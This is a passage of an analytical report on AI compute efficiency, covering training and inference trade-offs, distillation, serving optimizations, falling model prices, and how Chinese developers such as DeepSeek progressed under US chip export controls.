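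Older methods: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

Newer methods: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, problems to train on, or compute for experiments, because it was under pressure from competitors and each test on a larger model uses more compute.

GPT-5 is good evidence that capability can rise while the final training run shrinks, but much weaker evidence about progress under a chip shortage, because OpenAI's total research compute was growing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

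OpenAI's pre-training error shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer during that period, which could make the older and newer errors hard to compare.

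Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship model would again need more training compute, because post-training could not stay a small part of the total. The prediction seems to have been right. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports a training run of 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million to train. Both costs are rough estimates made by different methods, but they suggest that OpenAI did not keep relying on post-training alone once it had more chips.

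### Better data, or better use of it?

In an essay, Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2 and writes that Qwen3 performs vastly better, although their designs and training setups are nearly identical. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and contained a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Developers also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and build copies of websites in which models can practise tasks. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

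Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment to get some. A researcher would hold compute fixed and train models with either 2022 or 2025 methods on either 2022 or 2025 data. Comparing the four combinations would show how much each change contributes alone and whether newer methods benefit more from newer data than older methods do. The result would depend on the test used, because data aimed at mathematics might greatly raise mathematics scores without improving the prediction of ordinary web text.

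Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but isn't convinced that the numbers support it, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress.

Replications of GPT-2 provide some direct measurements. The original models trained on roughly 100 billion tokens. Using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, Karpathy matched the largest model's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens and the smallest model's with fewer than 10 billion. Because the model sizes were unchanged, this reduced training compute by factors of more than 3 and 10, respectively.

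Gundlach argues that much of this came from using data better. GPT-2's training text held only about 10 billion tokens, and OpenAI apparently trained on it at least ten times. Karpathy's small model needed only one pass through about the same amount of text. OpenAI might have saved much of the compute by collecting more text of the same quality, repeating it less and choosing a better balance between text and model size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2× to 4× gain. He also notes that FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely, and he is more sympathetic to Millidge's view on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

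A developer whose chip supply has stopped growing can save compute by ending needless repetition only once, and current developers have presumably already done so. They can keep improving the text itself, but that also takes compute. A model has to run to generate synthetic data, and published figures for training compute may not include this.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. These outputs are often easier to learn from than ordinary text because they can include explanations, or the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

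Training the distilled student model took about 33 times less compute than training BERT, its teacher, but the student was slightly worse. Because BERT had to be trained first, the two models together took 1.03 times BERT's compute, so the first developer to reach this level of capability saved no training compute. A later developer with access to the teacher can keep nearly all of the saving, which makes distillation especially attractive to companies with restricted access to chips.

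Davidson and colleagues found a gain of about 10× for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A leading developer has no better model to use as a teacher, but it can still distil its own best model into one that takes less compute to run, which frees chips for research.

A model needs information from another source to surpass its teacher, such as a program that checks answers. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked. The smallest model's improvement was larger than the gap between it and a model with 22 times the training compute. In a related test, a small model learned from a larger one's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when it trained only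 on those that passed the check. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses the same kind of information, which is why it can improve on the best existing models when distillation alone can't.

### When a larger training run is cheaper than longer answers

Longer reasoning moves compute from training, which happens once, to inference, which happens with every answer. A calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let C be the compute used to train the current model and S the compute needed to serve it over its lifetime with short answers. Suppose the developer wants the improvement that a tenfold larger training run would bring.

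It could get this improvement from longer answers instead. Ord cites estimates that 1,000× more inference compute is worth about as much as 100× more training compute. At the same exchange rate, a tenfold training run is worth 10^1.5, or about 32×, in inference compute. The alternative is to train the larger model. If the developer divides the extra compute equally between model size and data, as Chinchilla recommends, the model becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as large, and each token takes 3.2 times as much compute. The two options cost the same when

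C + 32 S = 10 C + 3.2 S

S ≈ 0.3 C

Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so the larger training run breaks even once the model has produced nearly as many tokens in short answers as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a service that would produce a million tokens a second with short answers reaches that point in under four months. If the model will be used beyond that point, the larger training run takes less compute in total.

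The break-even point rises substantially if models learn to reason more briefly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. If longer reasoning required only 10× the inference compute rather than 32×, the break-even point would rise to S ≈ 1.3 C, or about four times as many tokens as in training.

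Longer reasoning also looks better if only a few questions need it. If 5% of answers take 32 times as much compute and the rest stay short, average compute per answer rises only 2.6×. The larger model raises it 3.2× for every answer, so the larger training run never saves compute overall. It still could if the developer kept the small model for easy questions or distilled the large one. Techniques that reduce the compute needed to serve each token also favour longer answers.

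The break-even calculation leaves out the delay caused by a fixed stock of chips. If the current model took three months to train on all the chips available for training, a run ten times as large would take two and a half years. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, the developer could get the same tenfold gain in about two years without the larger run. Longer reasoning is available immediately, but the chips that produce the extra tokens can't serve other users or run experiments at the same time.

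## Prices and serving costs of deployed models

Serving a model to users occupies chips that its developer could otherwise use for research. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for serving and 40% for research (training and experiments). If better software lets each serving chip handle twice as many requests, serving the same users takes only 30% of the chips. The research share then rises to 70%, which has the same effect as buying 75% more research chips. Even if serving required no chips, the research share would rise only to 100%, or 2.5 times its starting level.

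Cheaper inference also helps research directly. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, and the AI agents that now run experiments need inference for every step. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

### Getting more tokens from each chip

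Batching spreads the cost of reading the model's parameters during decode across many users, because one pass through the parameters can produce everyone's next token. Epoch AI works through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the model's trillion parameters take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576,000 GB a second, so one pass takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the batch takes

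time = max(1.5 B, 869 + 0.5 B) milliseconds

The first term is arithmetic and the second is memory traffic. With 100 users, the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, it produces about 667,000, six times as many. Beyond that point, arithmetic speed limits output, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Real systems are slower than this: when Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

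The formula assumes that the rack reads the next batch of prompts (prefill) while it writes answers to the current one (decode), so prefill uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. Without this overlap, the batch of 870 would take about 1.7 times as long.

Large batches make replies slower. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI chip benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, describe a configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output per chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A company short of chips can therefore serve more people by answering more slowly. But some customers pay extra for fast replies, which gives companies a reason to run some of their hardware very inefficiently.

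Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits reduces memory traffic in proportion to the bits saved. Chips running the open model GLM-5 must read about 42 GB of parameters per token at 8 bits and 21 GB at 4 bits. Rounding too coarsely makes a model's answers worse, so little further saving is possible below 4 bits.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. If the draft model predicts four tokens and the first three match the main model's choices, the system keeps those three and uses the main model's own choice for the fourth. Reading the main model's parameters once then yields four tokens instead of one. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output by only 1.6× to 2×, because it doesn't speed up prefill. Checking predictions takes extra arithmetic,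 so the method helps only when memory reads limit speed and leave arithmetic capacity idle. Batching uses the same idle capacity, so the gains from the two methods can't simply be multiplied.

### Attention memory

A batch can only include as many users as the memory has room for. For every token in a conversation, the model stores a key, which later tokens use to judge its relevance, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Attention runs many such comparisons in parallel, called heads, and in the standard design each head in each layer has its own keys and values:

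bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 64 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 ≈ 2.6 million bytes

or 2.6 MB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 262 GB. The GB200 rack has 13,400 GB of fast memory, so it could hold about 50 such conversations, even before making room for the model.

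Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, and multi-query attention makes all of them share one set.

| Design | Key-value heads | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 64 | 2.6 MB | 262 GB |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
| Multi-query | 1 | 0.04 MB | 4 GB |

With 8 key-value heads, the rack could hold about 400 of these conversations. But sharing can make a model worse, as it did in the small training runs by Sanderson and colleagues, so it would count as a step backwards in a study of training alone.

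Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers per token in each layer. Kimi K2.6 uses this design and needs only about 280 MB to store this data for 8,000 tokens, or 3.5 GB for 100,000. The design requires roughly three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode, but this is usually worthwhile because decode leaves arithmetic capacity unused.

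Attention memory matters most for agents, which have long conversations and write short replies. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded coding sessions on more than 1,000 chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of each request repeats the conversation so far, so a system with enough memory to keep the keys and values it has already computed avoids a great deal of arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more fast memory than the B200. A B300 system serving 384 sessions found 91% of the stored keys and values it needed in fast memory, while a B200 system serving 196 sessions found 73% and had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory.

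Software can waste this memory. In one setup, it often sent returning conversations to a chip that didn't hold their earlier results, so the system reused only 29% of earlier work when it could have reused 96%. Some newer models avoid part of the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a fixed-size memory, similar to the LSTM's.

### Software gains on unchanged chips

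Repeated tests of one model on one type of chip provide the most direct evidence of gains on fixed hardware. The PyTorch project reports that DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced about 2,200 tokens a second per Nvidia GB300 chip when the model was released in April 2026 and about 11,200 in June, at the same speed for each user. Part of this fivefold gain came from turning on speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* describes a 110-fold gain in 26 days on an AMD chip.

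Neither result is a yearly rate. The AMD software started at 20 tokens a second per chip, so most of the 110× came from fixing software that barely worked. The gains also stop as the software approaches the chip's physical limits, and the optimization work starts again with the next model design.

A chip freeze might give engineers more time to tune software for existing chips. They now concentrate on the newest ones, and Quilici and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Nvidia's older Hopper chips on Kimi K3 partly to a lack of tuning. But Hopper chips also have less memory than newer chips, and software can only partly make up for that.

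### Estimating the yearly gain from prices

Companies rarely publish what serving costs them, so researchers use prices instead. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged. Their prices, recovered from archived web pages, run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

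log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit function stretches the scale for scores near 0% and 100%. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. In their main analysis they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on the mock AIME mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering problems, they fell 4.7× a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval includes no decline.

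To separate algorithms from profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open models. Any company can serve these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The decline was 4.6× on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on the AIME. They then divided by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 1.43×:

4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

4.7 / 1.43 ≈ 3.3

This is the source of the common figure of 3× a year for inference. The 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5× to 6.8×.

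The hardware adjustment may be too small. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, and using that rate would barely change the result. But nearly all of the growth came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. If the chips that served these models had improved that fast, algorithms would account for only 2.3× a year. The true correction is probably smaller than that doubling implies, because providers were still using many older chips.

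The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the hardware-adjusted price rose slightly over time on GPQA Diamond and fell by only 1.9× a year on the AIME. They think this is because many developers prioritize other things, such as speed, over a low price for a given benchmark score. That explanation is plausible, but it means the 3× figure describes the best-value models rather than the typical one.

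### What the 3× includes

Gundlach and colleagues count everything except hardware as algorithmic progress, including better data, distillation and mixture of experts, so some of the gain comes from small new models that match large old ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes the similarity between this rate and the 3× a year for pre-training as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. However, the two rates should differ if better pre-training were the only cause. Under the Chinchilla recipe, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a training method that is 3× as efficient would shrink the model needed for a given score by a factor of only √3, or about 1.7, and the remaining factor of 1.9 would have to come from something else.

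Some of the 3× could come from better serving methods and from using fewer parameters for each token. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla recommends, or distil it from a larger one. Both make serving cheaper but use more compute in training. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer would have to take that compute from other work, so the net gain is less than 3×.

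### Larger estimates and their causes

Other studies find much faster declines. In 2025, Epoch AI examined six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9× and 900× a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year. That study used prices per token, which don't account for the longer answers of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower. They also started from a later date and included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, which they say contributed to the difference.

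Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and still found that the cost per question fell 13× a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell 7× to 10× a year on games and 16× to 19× on mathematics, though not always steadily. On the very hard FrontierMath problems, they hardly moved for a long stretch and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

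The 13× figure combines several causes, and some of them don't free any chips. For example, a company that spends $1 to serve a request charges $4 at a 75% profit margin and $2 at a 50% margin, so lowering the margin halves the price without changing the compute used. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a margin of about 50% on its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. Cutting a 50% margin to zero would halve the price, but a company could then lower it further only by reducing its costs or selling at a loss. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspects that selling at a loss is already common.

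The timing of the price declines fits a shrinking profit margin. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices for all models fell 1.2 times as fast as prices for open models on science questions and 2.5 times as fast in mathematics, which gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

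Benchmarks probably overstate the decline as well. Epoch AI notes that small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle in general use. It also expects that models below some size will not make good general agents, however developers train them.

Prices per token fall much more slowly within a market segment than at a fixed benchmark score. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Customers in each segment have presumably received much of the improvement as better models rather than as lower prices.

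| Source | What it tracks | Decline per year | Adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Token price at a fixed score | 9× to 900× | None |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13× | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost at a fixed score, all models | 5× to 12× | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost at a fixed score, open models | About 3× | Hardware and, in part, margins |
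| Du | Token price within a market tier | 1.6× to 1.9× | None |

The 3× is most relevant to a developer that wants to know how much more it can do with its existing chips, but the figure may be somewhat too high.

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI companies' own computing bills have gone up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

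One reason is that people want the best model, and running it has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the new best model needs a hundred times as much inference per answer, each answer costs ten times as much.

They also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running the benchmark had stayed constant. The rate falls by about half on GPQA Diamond, from 1.30 to 0.68 units a year on the stretched scale, but only from 2.6 to 2.2 on the AIME. A limit on inference would therefore have slowed progress much more on science questions than on mathematics. A chip freeze would have slowed progress somewhat more than a constant budget, which still bought better hardware each year.

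Lower prices also attract more use. Suppose serving becomes g times as efficient, prices fall by the same factor, and each 1% fall in price raises use by about e%. The compute needed then changes by a factor of

g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

For a 3× gain, compute needs fall by 42% if e is 0.5 and rise by 73% if e is 1.5. The second case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) applies the term to AI, where token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell. That growth doesn't prove e is above 1, since the models also improved and companies found new uses for them.

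Rents for chips can rise at the same time, because what a company will pay for a chip depends on what the chip can earn:

revenue per hour = tokens per hour × price per token

If software raises a chip's output fivefold and competition cuts the token price to a third, the chip brings in 67% more revenue per hour. A company renting the chip can then afford a higher rent even though its customers pay less per token. This would help explain why renewals of old Hopper rentals have cost up to twice the original rate.

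So far, new demand seems to have absorbed most of the efficiency gains. Rents haven't fallen, as they should have if the gains had ended the shortage, and Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours. But the shortage would be much worse without the gains, because today's volume of requests would need several times as many chips. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive if demand keeps outrunning supply, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match earlier frontier models.

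A developer with a fixed stock of chips could still use the chips freed by more efficient serving for research. It would have to keep its prices up as its costs fell, so that new users didn't take up the freed chips. This would also raise its profit on each request, but a competitor with more chips could charge less and take its customers.

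## Developers with restricted access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts exports of the machines that make them. Chinese developers have since worked with a small fraction of American computing power, yet their best models have stayed only about seven months behind the best American ones. This is the closest thing, though imperfect, to a natural experiment on how a chip shortage affects progress.

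### Export controls as an experiment

Chinese AI developers have much less compute than American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the difference at one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

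Despite the controls, Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). They have also rented chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, though the US government has recently tightened its rules on these rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

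In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined capacity of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Half of Huawei's chips probably use a slower kind of memory instead, and about a third depend on high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

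Export controls aren't the only cause of Chinese labs' chip shortage. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the labs, especially startups, also lack capital. Chinese developers can learn from American models and research.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the first export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

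V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. All but the first three of its 61 layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One of these processes every token. A router scores the other 256 by how well they match the token's internal representation, u, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores:

output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and the weights g₁ to g₈ come from the scores and add up to 1. Other tokens go to other experts, so the model can store far more information than a 37-billion-parameter model while doing similar arithmetic per token. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations. However, the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, so mixture of experts saves much less memory than arithmetic.

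If the router sent most of the work to a few experts, the chips holding them would be overloaded while others sat idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven use during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores used to choose experts according to how busy each expert has been. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the MATH benchmark score from 37.2% to 39.6% with the same training data.

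DeepSeek also sped up most of the arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so scaling a large grid of values to fit one extreme value rounds the small ones to almost nothing. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

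Mixture of experts creates heavy traffic between chips because a token's experts are often on different chips. In V3, communication took about as long as computation, so overlapping the two perfectly would take half as long as doing them in turn. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that handles two groups of tokens at once, so the chips can compute on one group while the other group's data is in transit. The engineers also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers were less than a third as fast as those inside them.

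### Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 15 trillion training tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours for it. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the two pre-training runs come to

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

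Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

V3 therefore took about one-eleventh as much compute. DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, under the same conditions:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on varied text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 82.7 |
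| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |

The models are about equal at predicting text and recalling facts, but V3 is much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained V3 on a larger share of mathematics and programming data than its previous model, so some of V3's advantage in these skills probably came from the change in data.

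V3 also took one-eleventh as many chip-hours. DeepSeek's and Meta's chips both averaged about 330 trillion operations per second during training, so essentially all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. The 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping schedule probably made up for the H800's slower links and the extra traffic from mixture of experts, which could otherwise have used up much of the saving.

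An elevenfold gain in five months is well above any ordinary rate of progress, and even Scher's estimate for catch-up, 60× a year, would give only 5.5×. But Llama 3.1 405B is an easy model to beat on efficiency. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had already used mixture of experts in a translation model in 2020, and that it was a popular research topic throughout 2024. V3's saving in operations per token was only about twofold against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 85.0 on MMLU and 54.4 on MATH.

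### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek puts V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure became famous in January 2025, after the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The sum covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and, presumably, the compute used to develop the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned from in post-training. These omissions matter because experiments often cost more than the final run. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more compute for experiments than for final training, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with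 the GPTs* (2026).

At the same chip rental rate, Meta's run would cost about $62 million, which is the fair comparison with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Comparing DeepSeek's figure with an American company's whole research budget would make the gain look far larger.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the shortage in 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

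6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is three times V3's after 16 months, which is growth of about 2.3× a year, compared with an average of about 5× a year for frontier language models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which also counts post-training, is roughly 50 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute.

Many of V4's improvements reduce the compute and memory needed for long conversations. The model compresses the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries, and in some layers it reads only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much attention memory as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. For post-training, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding,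 then distilled them into one model.

DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei chips, starting with serving users, which is easier than training models. In December 2026 it published its software for serving users on these chips, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. DeepSeek still plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Software is part of the difficulty. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects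 developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

Another developer, Zhipu, has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Its chief executive, Tang Jie, says that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

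Estimates of how far a model is behind the frontier depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was 3 to 6 months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put the model's overall lag at about 8 months. V4-Pro did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, scoring 97% on one of them while GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software-engineering test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look worse. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the private test is probably better evidence of general ability.

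| Source | Models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, reasoning only | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK institute's estimate of the lag, which NDTV reported in July 2026, was down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led Axios to declare that China had erased the American lead. By late November, the United States was ahead again, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 47. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

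A small difference in score can represent months of progress. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag for this reason.

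### How much efficiency is there to explain?

The lag can be compared with what the difference in chips alone would predict. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12× a year, as in the cautious case of 4× from chips and 3× from algorithms, then a developer with one-sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods should be behind by

12 × ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 13 months

IFP reached the same figure from the historical relationship between compute and capability. The actual lag of seven months corresponds to a difference in effective compute of only 12^(7/12), or about 4.3×. Chinese developers would then get about 3.7 times (16 / 4.3) as much out of each unit of compute as American developers. With ChinaTalk's nine-month lag, the advantage falls to 2.5×.

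The implied advantage shrinks further if algorithms improve faster. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, effective compute grows 40× a year and the predicted lag is nine months. A seven-month lag then implies an advantage of 1.9×, and a nine-month lag implies none.

This calculation is rough because it uses each side's total compute without subtracting the share that goes to serving users. But it suggests that Chinese developers get at most about four times as much out of their compute as American ones, and possibly no more at all, even though V3 beat one American model by a factor of 11. That limit includes both any gain from scarcity and everything Chinese companies learn from the leaders.

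### Learning from American models

Distillation could account for most of the advantage, if there is one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. Anthropic later reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

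In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. But this method, called distillation, transfers less to smaller models. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%.

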